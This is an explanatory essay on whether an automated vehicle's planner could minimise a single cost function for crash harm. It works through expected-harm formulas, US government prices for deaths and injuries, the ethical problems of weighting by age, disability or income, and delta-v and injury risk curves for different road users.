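# Can a single cost function capture the harm of a car crash? What it would take to estimate and weigh harm to all road users

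## The proposal: make the harm of a crash the cost to be minimised

In an automated vehicle, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. It uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect the surroundings, and it predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. A part of the software called the planner compares the paths the vehicle could take, called trajectories, and picks one. Engineers call the vehicle the planner controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from others on the road. The planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), but the vehicle follows the chosen trajectory only for a moment before the planner plans again with new data.

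Modern planners choose a path by optimisation, using two kinds of criteria. A constraint is a condition that the path must meet, such as staying clear of obstacles, and a cost is a quantity that the planner keeps as low as it can, such as jerky acceleration. The cost function adds the costs into a single number for each path, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest number. Designers therefore have to include in the cost function everything they want from the vehicle that they have not written as a constraint.

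### Two terms and two weights

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) illustrates a cost function with a simple steering problem, in which the ego vehicle should follow a desired line, such as the centre of its lane. The planner predicts the vehicle's position at N moments along a path and measures the error e(i), the distance between the vehicle and the line, at each moment. The cost is the sum of the squared errors. Squaring stops errors to the left from cancelling errors to the right, and it makes one large error add more to the cost than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

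A vehicle that chased every small error would saw at the wheel, which makes for a rough ride and wears out the steering. So Gerdes and Thornton add a second term, for the change in the steering angle δ from each moment to the next:

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 \;+\; C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)|$$

C₁ and C₂ are the weights. Raising C₂ makes the vehicle steer more gently but lets it drift more from the line; lowering C₂ has the opposite effect.

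Take two invented paths through a bend. The first hugs the line, with a squared-error total of 1 and a steering total of 6. The second drifts wide, with totals of 4 and 2. If both weights are 1, the paths cost 7 and 6, and the vehicle drifts. Raise C₁ to 2 and they cost 8 and 10, so now the vehicle hugs the line, though nothing about the road or the vehicle is different. (Doubling both weights would have had no effect on the choice. Only their ratio matters here: it is a rate of exchange between drift and steering.)

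Gerdes and Thornton mention two ways to set the weights. The weights can reflect real costs of running the system, or an engineer can tune them until the vehicle drives acceptably. Tuning works well enough for steering. But an engineer can't tune the weight on a broken hip by test driving, so a cost function for harm depends much more on weights that reflect real costs.

### From path error to harm

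Gerdes and Thornton trace the idea of steering by hazard to a 1938 model of human driving by Gibson and Crooks, in which surrounding objects attract or repel the driver, and to engineers who later used the same idea to create virtual force fields and bumpers around a car. If every object has a hazard value, the best path is the one with the least hazard, but these values measure hazard only to the car being controlled, called the ego vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton briefly sketch a broader, societal version, which would estimate the damage to the different road users and treat it as the cost to be reduced. That cost would include property damage, injury and death. Estimating it would require massive amounts of information about the surrounding objects and a way to predict how collisions turn out, perhaps from the records of past crashes.

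Gerdes and Thornton compare a planner of this kind to act consequentialism. Consequentialist theories judge actions only by their results. The "act" version applies that test to each single act, while other versions apply it to general rules. Similarly, an optimising planner lists the acts open to it, assigns a value to what each would bring about, and chooses the best. Because it re-plans all the time, it can judge each situation afresh. However, Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that programmers wrote the logic months or years before the crash, so the vehicle assesses the situation on the spot but uses values fixed in advance. Gerdes and Thornton also state that the comparison holds only if a cost function can capture what matters ethically about an action.

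Written out in full, the proposal gives each path u an expected harm:

$$H(u)=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}P(k\mid u)\sum_{s}P(s\mid k,i)\,c(s)$$

Here i stands for a road user, meaning anyone on or beside the road who could be harmed, inside a vehicle or out of one. The letter k stands for a possible collision, and s for its severity, from property damage through injury to death. The vertical bar means "given". For each path, person and possible collision, the planner multiplies the probability of the collision by the probability of each severity if the collision happens, and by the cost of that severity. It adds up the products for each path and takes the path with the smallest total. In a pile-up, where the first impact alters the second, the whole sequence has to count as one "collision" k, or the total will be wrong.

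Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, had already published a more compact version, which multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability given the chosen path and sums the results. His example shows why the probabilities are needed. An oncoming bus veers into the ego vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids any damage if the bus swings back and causes a severe crash if it doesn't. A planner that considered only the best possible outcome of each path would squeeze past, and one that considered only the worst would take the head-on crash. To weigh the options properly, the planner needs an estimate of how likely the bus is to swing back. Goodall thinks this is unlikely because the bus has already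 drifted so far.

The formula needs collision probabilities, which depend on where everyone will be in a second or two and therefore on guesses about what they will do. It also needs injury probabilities, meaning how likely a person is to be bruised, break a bone or die if the car hits them at a given speed and angle. Finally, it needs prices, so that a crumpled door and a broken hip can be measured in the same unit. Goodall calls working out the possible outcomes and their probabilities the most technically complex part of his own formula, and the severity function the most morally difficult.

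The fourth demand is a rule for adding harm across people. A plain sum gives everyone's harm the same weight, regardless of who created the danger. It also treats a small risk to each of ten people the same as a risk ten times as large to one person. That may well be the right rule, but choosing it is a moral decision, which designers can easily make without noticing.

### A pedestrian and an oncoming car

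D'Amato and colleagues, a group of Ford engineers together with Gerdes, work through a scene on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. A pedestrian steps out in front of the ego vehicle, too close for it to stop. The vehicle can brake as hard as possible in its own lane and probably hit the pedestrian at a reduced speed, or it can brake and steer across the line towards an oncoming car.

Write h for the expected harm to someone once a collision happens, that is, the innermost sum of the formula. Leaving aside the ego vehicle's occupants in the first case, since hitting a pedestrian generally hurts them much less than hitting a car would, the two paths compare like this:

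$$H(\text{brake}) = p_1\,h_{\text{ped}}$$

$$H(\text{brake and steer}) = p_2\,h'_{\text{ped}} + p_3\,(h_{\text{ego}}+h_{\text{onc}})$$

The probability of hitting the pedestrian is p₁ on the first path and p₂ on the second. p₂ should be smaller, but it isn't zero, because the pedestrian may jump the same way as the car. The harm h′ differs from h because the speeds differ, since tyres have less grip left for slowing a car while they are turning it. The probability of hitting the oncoming car is p₃, which depends on a driver who has had no warning and may brake, freeze or swerve. Everything after the plus sign in the second line is harm that the ego vehicle's own manoeuvre would cause, partly to people who had nothing to do with the emergency. The formula doesn't account for this, and the path with the smaller total is chosen.

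The first half of the scene does happen. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to the US road-safety regulator's notice opening an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to preliminary information from police, the child entered the road outside the crosswalk, away from the crossing guard on duty. D'Amato and colleagues concede that the full dilemma, in which either path leads to a collision, is uncommon in practice.

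### The gap left to a cyclist

The planner uses the cost function all the time, not only in such dilemmas, which are rare. When the car overtakes a cyclist, for example, the planner has to set how much room to leave. If the car passes close, a wobble could lead to a collision. Passing wide moves the car nearer to oncoming traffic, and staying behind delays everybody in it. Gerdes and Thornton name other such choices, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and the space to give a pedestrian standing at a corner. A crash is unlikely in any of these cases, but each choice shifts a little risk from one person to another.

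A planner also has to weigh harm against other goals. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner in which a path's normal cost is the sum of a risk term, a comfort term and a mobility term, which rewards reaching the destination quickly. Suppose the designers multiply the weights on injury, death and damage by ten. In the scene with the pedestrian, if only harm counts, the choice stays the same because both totals grow tenfold. Behind the cyclist, the choice may change, because the risk of passing now counts ten times as much while the penalty for waiting stays the same. A dilemma therefore tests only how the designers weigh harms against each other, while ordinary driving also tests how they weigh harm against time and comfort.

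*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a Google patent filed in 2012, applies the arithmetic to an everyday decision. A self-driving car is behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it must decide whether to move into the next lane to see better. The inventors list the bad events that could follow, multiply a magnitude for each by its probability, and add the results. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which makes 1. Another car hitting the vehicle from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per cent, which makes 3. The whole list adds up to 8 and the better view is worth 30, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right at the light, the inventors add 50 for spoiling the turn, and the car stays in its lane.

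These figures are only illustrative, but all the possible collisions on the list add up to 6.5, and an awkward detour counts for more than seven times as much. This may be reasonable, since the detour is certain and the crashes are very improbable. But whoever fills in the column of magnitudes is deciding how much danger to accept for a convenient turn.

### "Seems infeasible"

After sketching the proposal, Gerdes and Thornton largely argue against it. Their first doubt is about how to define the cost. A car that minimises total damage may injure its own occupants to spare others. Society might admire this, but buyers would not want such a car. If the cost function instead gives heavy weight to the occupants' injuries, it gives pedestrians little protection. Gerdes and Thornton also borrow a case from Goodall, in which the car must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one with the helmet,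 because that rider is more likely to survive. Applying this rule systematically would penalise riders for wearing helmets.

Their second doubt is whether a car can get the information it needs. To choose between the motorcyclists, it has to detect the helmet, and knowing another car's make and model helps it predict what a collision will do to the occupants. Laser scanners and cameras often cannot supply such details, and the software sometimes misjudges even what kind of object is ahead. Gerdes and Thornton see questionable value in calculating in fine detail how an object will fare in a crash if the car is unsure what the object is. They conclude that a purely consequentialist approach with a single cost function "seems infeasible". They keep costs for path tracking, comfort and some ethical matters, and use constraints for avoiding collisions.

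Better sensors and better crash data can reduce the second doubt but not the first. They may even strengthen the first, since a car that can't detect helmets can't discriminate against people who wear them. In 2022 D'Amato and colleagues still held that nobody could accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. Gerdes went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), saying that a system that claimed to do the utilitarian calculation in an instant would be "not only ethically dubious, but practically impossible". He argued that too much about any collision is unknowable, including what the other people will do and how a particular impact will affect them.

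The practical half of that claim seems too strong. We calculate expected values when we can't know the outcome, as insurers do when they set premiums without knowing who will crash. The planner needs estimates good enough to rank two paths correctly, and whether it can have them is an empirical question about data and sensors. Geisslinger and colleagues have run a version of the calculation in 2,000 simulated scenarios, partly by narrowing what they estimated. Their harm estimate covers only personal injury, on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves out property damage. They also deliberately decline to say whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life.

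## Putting property damage, injury and death on one scale

Geisslinger and colleagues left property out of their estimate and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. A government with a road budget has to weigh such harms against each other, because it chooses between projects that save lives, time and money in different proportions. US agencies have therefore already priced nearly everything on the planner's list, from a dented door to a death. They set these prices to judge regulations and construction projects, and an engineer who uses them in a cost function also adopts the assumptions behind them.

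In *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a presentation for applicants to a federal grant programme, Riesenberg (2026), an economist at the Department of Transportation, works through an invented example of a railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years. A $50 million project would separate the road from the track. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year, at $13.7 million per death, gives an annual safety benefit of $9.59 million. Sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait for a train adds only about $403,000 a year. After discounting, ten years of benefits come to about $57 million and the cost comes to $41 million. The benefits exceed the cost almost entirely because of the deaths the project would prevent.

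### From small risks to the price of a death

The $13.7 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2024. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) defines it as the additional cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce expected deaths by one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the Department updates with new annual values, lists $14.2 million for 2025.

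Imagine 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying on the road this year, and who would each pay $1,420 to remove it. Removing the risk for all of them prevents one death on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million:

$$\text{VSL}=\frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}}=\frac{1{,}420}{1/10{,}000}=14{,}200{,}000$$

Each of the 10,000 people has put a price on a small change in their own risk, not on their own life. The VSL is the sum of those prices per death prevented.

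In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which makes the death of a retired person cost almost nothing. Economists now either ask people what they would pay for safety or infer it from what people do. The Department uses the second method, relying in particular on wage studies, which compare pay in jobs with different risks of death and use statistics to separate the effect of danger from other influences on pay. Trottenberg and Rivkin list fifteen such studies that draw on the US census of fatal workplace injuries. They excluded six, two of them because the results ($22 million and $36 million) were implausibly high, and averaged the other nine, which ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million. The average was $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It has since risen to $14.2 million because of inflation and rising real incomes.

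The figure is an average of estimates that differ by almost a factor of two, even after outliers were removed. Trottenberg and Rivkin tell analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, which would be about $8 million and $20 million today.

### Pricing an injury

In principle, economists could price injuries in the same way, by finding out what people would pay to avoid each kind. But studies mostly cover an average injury that makes someone miss a day of work, so the Department uses medical measures instead. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades single injuries from 1 to 6, and a person's MAIS (Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale) is the grade of their worst one. Researchers rated each type of injury, by severity and duration, in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. They then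 used these ratings to calculate the share of a victim's remaining quality-adjusted life lost to an injury of each grade. For a serious injury the share is 10.5 per cent, so the Department values preventing one at 0.105 of the VSL.

Trottenberg and Rivkin give the fractions below, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (2025), the agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses them. The dollar values and the last column are calculated from a VSL of $14.2 million.

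| MAIS | Severity | Fraction of VSL | Value | Injuries that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Not survivable | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

With this table, we can answer the question that Geisslinger and colleagues left open. Two critical injuries cost 1.186 times as much as a death, so a planner using these costs would choose a path that is certain to kill one person over one that is certain to leave two people critically injured. Whether that is right depends on the two people's injuries, because each fraction is an average over very different ones, and a broken bone that heals can share a grade with a brain injury that doesn't. The scale also counts only a person's worst injury,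 so three serious injuries to one person cost the same as one.

Because every injury is valued as a fixed fraction of the VSL, an error in the VSL doesn't affect how the planner ranks injuries against deaths. If the true figure were $8 million, every value in the fourth column would shrink by the same proportion and the last column would stay the same. Injuries and deaths would, however, count for less relative to anything with its own market price, such as a car.

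### From police codes to medical grades

Most crash records don't contain medical grades. Police officers enter a letter at the scene, on the scale known as KABCO, and an officer at the roadside can't see a slow internal bleed. So the Department converts each letter into a probability distribution over medical grades, using a matrix from the road-safety regulator NHTSA. If f(m) is the fraction of the VSL for grade m, the value of a letter is

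$$V(\text{letter})=\text{VSL}\times\sum_{m}P(m\mid\text{letter})\,f(m)$$

Suppose that among people coded C ("possible injury"), 20 per cent have no injury, 68 per cent a minor one, 10 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a serious one. With the 2023 VSL of $13.2 million, the average value per person is about $117,000. Minor injuries make up more than two thirds of these invented cases but less than a quarter of the total value. The rest comes from the 12 per cent of people with moderate or serious injuries, who were worse off than they looked.

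The real values, in 2023 dollars per person, are in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024).

| Police code | Meaning | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
| K | Killed | $13,200,000 |
| A | Incapacitating injury | $1,254,700 |
| B | Non-incapacitating injury | $246,900 |
| C | Possible injury | $118,000 |
| O | No injury | $5,300 |

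The conversion puts $5,300 in the last row because some people whom the police record as unhurt have an injury that shows up later. The Department would assign this amount if between one in seven and one in eight people recorded as unhurt had a minor injury and the rest had none.

A planner whose harm model predicts medical grades needs the MAIS prices, and one whose model was fitted to police records needs the KABCO prices. Using the wrong table can cause large errors. In 2023 dollars, a "minor" injury on the MAIS scale costs $39,600, while a "possible" injury on the KABCO scale costs three times as much. Converting between the scales also doesn't correct for officers' errors or unreported crashes.

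### What the total includes

For property, the U.S. Department of Transportation uses $9,500 for a crash that damages only vehicles. The average crash of this kind involves 1.77 vehicles, which makes about $5,400 per vehicle, again in 2023 dollars. (By coincidence, that is almost the same as the hidden harm to a person whom the police record as unhurt.)

When the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration prices truck and bus crashes, it supplements the fraction of the VSL with the economic costs of each injury, such as medical care, lost productivity and legal fees. It also adds property damage and the cost of the traffic jam. By this method, the average cost is $49,261 for a crash that injures nobody, about $331,000 for one that injures someone, and about $15.2 million for a fatal one.

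NHTSA's study of all US crashes in 2019, revised in 2023, also separates economic costs from lost quality of life. The truck and bus agency still took its economic costs from that study in 2025. The economic cost was $340 billion, and adding lost quality of life brought the total to nearly $1.4 trillion. The difference of about a trillion dollars is the value people place on avoiding pain, disability and death, beyond bills and lost wages. An engineer who based a cost function's prices on insurance payments would therefore risk missing most of the harm. The function would count repair bills almost in full but undercount injuries and deaths, so the planner would protect cars at the expense of people.

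### A minor injury against a new car

Even the full prices lead to a result that many people would find repugnant. A minor injury is priced at $42,600. If the ego vehicle's only options are to wreck an empty parked car worth $60,000 or to hit a cyclist, causing a certain minor injury but no other damage, the planner will choose to hit the cyclist because that is $17,400 cheaper.

The example assumes the planner knows how a collision will turn out, which no planner can. A car that touches a cyclist may knock them under another vehicle, so the planner has to include the whole range of outcomes in its cost estimate. If the injury has a 90 per cent chance of being minor, a 9 per cent chance of being moderate and a 1 per cent chance of being serious, the expected cost is about $113,000, and the vehicle hits the parked car. Adding medical bills and lost work, as the truck and bus agency does, would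 raise the figure. Most collisions also don't write off a car, and the average damage of $5,400 per vehicle is less than a seventh of the price of a minor injury in the same year's dollars.

That makes the swap rarer, but it can still happen when the property is expensive and the injury is almost sure to be slight, for instance at walking pace next to a $150,000 sports car. If a designer raised the price of a minor injury to $150,000, then 95 minor injuries would equal one death, instead of 333, and the planner would more often accept a small risk of death to prevent minor injuries to a group of people. Raising all the injury prices and the VSL by the same factor avoids this, but it makes the vehicle more cautious in ordinary driving.

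The designer could also leave property out of the sum, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, or rank people above property whatever the amounts, as German rules do. If property is left out, another part of the planner has to stop the vehicle from scraping along parked cars when nobody would get hurt.

### Life years, age and disability

The Department uses QALYs to compare injuries with death, but not to compare one person's death with another's. A planner could do that by replacing the VSL with the number of quality-adjusted years each person stands to lose. If a 20-year-old has 60 such years left and a 75-year-old has 12, the younger person's death would count five times as much.

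Disability also reduces the QALYs gained by saving someone. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and one has a disability rated at 0.7 of full health. Saving that person gains 28 QALYs, and saving the other gains 40. A planner that minimised lost QALYs would steer towards the person with the disability, because of a rating that person may well reject.

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which health researchers use to measure the burden of disease, counts losses instead of gains. It adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, and multiplies the latter by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Like the QALY, it counts a young person's death as a greater loss than an older person's. Early versions also gave a year of young adulthood more weight than a year of childhood or old age, but researchers on the main global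 study of disease later dropped this weighting. The two measures treat a death differently, because a DALY calculation usually takes the years lost from a standard life table. In the example above, both deaths therefore count as 40 years lost. But if the analyst also counts the disability that the survivor goes on living with, the benefit of saving that person falls by 12 weighted years, which restores the gap between the two people.

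Under the rule in Trottenberg and Rivkin, the Department assigns one national value to preventing a death, regardless of age, income or mode of travel. It makes no adjustment for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly; analysts should only tell decision-makers that such groups are affected. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees goods such as toys and cribs, had guidance that valued children's lives at about double those of adults, but withdrew it in February 2026. Doubling the 2025 VSL would put the value of preventing a child's death at $28.4 million.

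The flat value also has a practical advantage in a cost function, because the vehicle doesn't have to guess, and possibly misjudge, anyone's age or health to put a value on their death.

### Whether lives and property are comparable at all

Trottenberg and Rivkin say that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a value for reductions in risk, not for life as such. This is their answer to the many people who would object to a single scale because no number of cars is worth a life. We do exchange small risks for money when we pay extra for a car with better brakes or take a dangerous job for higher wages.

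A planner can't avoid such exchanges either when it decides whether to pass the cyclist from the previous section. The U.S. Department of Transportation values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.10 and puts the average number of people in a car at 1.52, so waiting behind the cyclist for 30 seconds costs about 27 cents. In 2023 dollars, that is the price of a 1-in-49-million risk of death. A planner that weighs only death against delay should therefore pass if passing adds less risk than that and wait if it adds more. A designer who refuses to put a price on death still has to decide when the car may pass. Letting it pass at an added risk of 1 in 10 million in effect values a death at less than $2.7 million.

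Giving people strict priority over property doesn't avoid the need to compare the two. Every path carries some chance of injury, and two paths almost never carry exactly the same chance. If the vehicle always chose the path with the smaller chance, property damage would almost never affect its choice, and it would wreck an empty car to spare somebody a one-in-a-billion chance of a bruise. The designer could apply the priority only above some probability of injury, but setting that threshold requires judging how much risk to a person is acceptable to protect a given piece of property.

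The objection is still a good reason not to read too much into the number. People's choices imply an exchange rate, but people may not hold a stable one. When researchers ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the reduction, so one person's answers to different questions can imply quite different values for a death. A designer should treat $14.2 million as a convention supported by some evidence, and check whether the vehicle behaves differently at $8 million or $20 million.

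### From anonymous risks to the person in front of the car

A constant VSL works only for small risks. At the same rate, someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which is more than most people have. Trottenberg and Rivkin say that a constant VSL is inappropriate once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's annual income, because willingness to pay then stops rising in proportion to the risk. The risks in overtaking a cyclist are far below that limit, but a pedestrian who steps out too close for the car to stop may face a risk far above it. The evidence behind the VSL therefore supports its use in ordinary driving much better than its use in a dilemma.

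The wage studies also involve workers who consent to a risk in exchange for money, whereas a pedestrian or an oncoming driver has made no such agreement with the car's owner.

However, the price matters less in a dilemma than it seems to. If both paths threaten only death, the VSL cancels out, like the tenfold weights in the previous section. The choice then depends on adding up people's risks, which one can defend without any prices. Designers write the cost function long before anyone knows who will be the pedestrian and who will be in the oncoming car. If each of us is equally likely to end up in either place, the function that minimizes total harm also minimizes each person's expected harm, so each of us has a reason to want it. This argument is good where its condition holds, but it is weaker for someone who walks everywhere and never rides in an automated vehicle, since that person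 can only be the pedestrian.

Another difference between a ministry and a vehicle's planner, which seems more serious, is that officials treat the total as advice, while the software acts on it without anyone reading it first. Trottenberg and Rivkin write that their values are not a dividing line between justifiable and unjustifiable actions, and they ask analysts to state injuries and deaths separately as well as in total. Officials can then look at who would be hurt and reject the project with the better total. Designers who want anything besides the total to affect the vehicle's choice have to build it in beforehand.

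### Wealth on both sides of the sum

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A poor person may offer less for the same reduction in risk because they need the money for rent, so a lower offer doesn't mean that the person wants to live any less. Trottenberg and Rivkin adjust the VSL for income growth by assuming that it rises in proportion to real income. If the VSL also varied in proportion to income between individuals, someone with half the average income would have a VSL of $7.1 million, and a planner that used each person's own VSL would steer towards poorer people.

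The single national value prevents that. The U.S. Department of Transportation says nationwide averages can partly or fully deal with income differences among the people a project affects. This seems right for deaths and injuries within one country.

If a carmaker scaled the US values for death and injury to income, a death in a country with a fifth of US income would be valued at $2.84 million and a minor injury at $8,520. An imported car wouldn't sell there for a fifth of its US price, so the cost function would favor a minor injury over damage to a car far more often. The carmaker could use the same values everywhere, but then its vehicles would weigh risk against delay at a rate that local people might not choose.

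Wealth also affects the calculation through property damage, because property has market prices. The planner assigns the same $42,600 to a minor injury whoever suffers it, but it may accept that injury to save an $80,000 car and not to save a $20,000 one. If it has to hit one of two empty parked cars, it hits the cheaper one, whose owner is probably less able to afford the loss. Designers could deal with this as the Department deals with lives, by using an average cost for each degree of damage, whatever the car is worth. The planner would then underestimate the cost of some crashes and overestimate the cost of others, but it would no longer need to recognise expensive cars or have any reason to favour them.

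## From an impact to an injury: predicting who is hurt and how badly

To use the prices in the previous section, a planner needs the probability of each grade of injury. The harm model estimates this for every person in a predicted collision. It first uses the masses, speeds and directions of the two parties to calculate how much the velocity of each will change in the impact. It then converts that change into a probability of injury, using a curve that researchers have fitted to data from past crashes.

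### The change in velocity

Engineers call the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash delta-v. It predicts injury better than travelling speed does, because people get hurt when something stops them or throws them suddenly. A car that scrapes along a barrier at 100 km/h may lose only 10 km/h, while one that hits a bridge pillar at 50 km/h loses all 50.

Geisslinger and colleagues calculate delta-v for party A in a collision with party B as follows:

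$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,w,\qquad w=\sqrt{v_A^2-2\,v_A v_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2}$$

Here m is mass, v is speed just before the impact, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The second equation gives the closing speed w, the speed at which the two parties approach each other. This is the sum of their speeds in a head-on collision, where α is 180 degrees, and the difference in a rear-end collision, where α is zero. The fraction in front divides the closing speed between the parties and follows from the conservation of momentum, assuming the two move off together after the impact.

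Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car meet head-on, each at 50 km/h. The closing speed is 100 km/h, so the results are:

$$\Delta v_{\text{light}}=\frac{2{,}500}{4{,}000}\times 100=62.5\qquad \Delta v_{\text{heavy}}=\frac{1{,}500}{4{,}000}\times 100=37.5$$

The heavier car pushes the lighter one back, and the wreckage moves at 12.5 km/h in the heavier car's direction. The people in the lighter car go from 50 km/h forwards to 12.5 km/h backwards, while those in the heavier car only slow from 50 to 12.5 km/h.

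Now suppose the 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h. If the pedestrian's own walking speed is ignored, this gives:

$$\Delta v_{\text{ped}}=\frac{1{,}500}{1{,}580}\times 40\approx 38\qquad \Delta v_{\text{car}}=\frac{80}{1{,}580}\times 40\approx 2$$

The pedestrian's velocity changes by nearly 19 times as much as the car's, because the car has nearly 19 times the mass. The collision therefore does very unequal harm to the people in it. A harm model has to estimate harm to each person separately, because a single severity score for the whole collision would hide this difference.

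A heavy goods vehicle can have 20 times the mass of a car, and a factor of three between two cars is not unusual, according to the European Commission's *Speed and injury risk different speed levels*. By the formula, the lighter vehicle's velocity changes by 95 per cent of the closing speed in the first case and 75 per cent in the second.

The formula simplifies real crashes. Cars rebound a little, which adds to both delta-vs, and in a glancing blow the parties slide past each other and exchange only part of the closing speed. A pedestrian's body also folds over the front of the car instead of changing velocity all at once.

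### The injury risk function

An injury risk function gives the probability of an injury of at least a stated severity. Most researchers use a logistic curve, which Geisslinger and colleagues write like this:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

P is the probability, here of a serious or worse injury (MAIS3+), and e is the constant, about 2.718. c₀ sets the risk when delta-v is zero, c₁ sets how quickly the risk rises with delta-v, and c_area adjusts the risk for the part of the vehicle that was hit. The S-shaped curve starts almost flat, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1.

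With invented coefficients of 7.8 for c₀, 0.1 for c₁ and zero for c_area, the risk of a serious injury is about 18 per cent in the lighter car and 1.7 per cent in the heavier one. The lighter car's delta-v is less than twice the heavier car's, but the risk to its occupants is about ten times as high. If the heavier car had been hit on the door beside its occupants, with its delta-v unchanged and a c_area of 1, their risk would be 4.5 per cent.

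A planner that uses the prices in the previous section needs several curves, because the prices differ for each grade. It gets the probability of a moderate injury, for example, by subtracting the probability of a serious or worse injury from that of a moderate or worse one.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, provide three such curves. The two researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022, most of them in Michigan, in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. They use impact speed as the predictor, which makes little difference here because a pedestrian's delta-v is almost the same. Their curve for serious or worse injuries is

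$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-0.460+0.091x_1+0.039x_2-0.119x_3+0.029x_4+0.002x_1x_2$$

Each x is a value minus its average in the sample. x₁ is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, x₂ is the height of the hood's front edge minus 85.25 cm, x₃ is the pedestrian's sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) minus 0.59, and x₄ is the pedestrian's age minus 42.42 years.

The table applies the three formulas to an average pedestrian and an average vehicle. The published coefficients are rounded, so the results differ from the curves by a few percentage points. The last column multiplies the probabilities by the 2025 prices. It prices every serious, severe or critical injury as a serious one and treats everyone else as having a minor injury.

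| Impact speed | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Death | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 23% | 7% | 0.2% | $0.28 million |
| 30 km/h | 41% | 16% | 0.8% | $0.53 million |
| 40 km/h | 61% | 33% | 2.6% | $1.03 million |
| 50 km/h | 78% | 55% | 8.4% | $2.05 million |
| 60 km/h | 89% | 75% | 24% | $4.24 million |

In this range the expected cost roughly doubles with every 10 km/h. Deaths make up about 80 per cent of it at 60 km/h, but only 12 per cent at 20 km/h. A planner that counted only deaths would therefore miss most of the harm at the speeds where cars and pedestrians usually mix. The table also shows that braking reduces harm even when it can't prevent the collision. In the scene with the pedestrian and the oncoming car, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removes about three quarters of the expected harm to the pedestrian.

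### Cyclists, motorcyclists and people in cars

Researchers often compare road users by the speed at which the risk of a serious or worse injury reaches 10 per cent. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, fitted curves for people hit by the front of a passenger car, using crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose teams go to the scene and reconstruct each crash. Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, calculated similar thresholds at Waymo, using German data for people outside cars and US data for people in them.

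| Who is hit | Lübbe and colleagues, 2022 | Campolettano and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 29 km/h | 34 km/h |
| Cyclist | 44 km/h | 49 km/h |
| Motorcyclist | 48 km/h | 49 km/h |
| Car driver, all directions together | 112 km/h | – |
| Car occupant, frontal | – | 99 km/h |
| Car occupant, struck on their own side | – | 73 km/h |
| Car occupant, rear-end | – | 126 km/h |

All the speeds in the 2022 column are closing speeds, as are the Waymo figures for car occupants. The Waymo figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are impact speeds.

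The two studies agree well, but both use German crash data for people outside cars, so they are less independent than they seem. Monfort and Mueller put the American threshold for pedestrians at 24 km/h. They attribute the difference to taller vehicles, because their curve for a US passenger car of median height is close to the German one.

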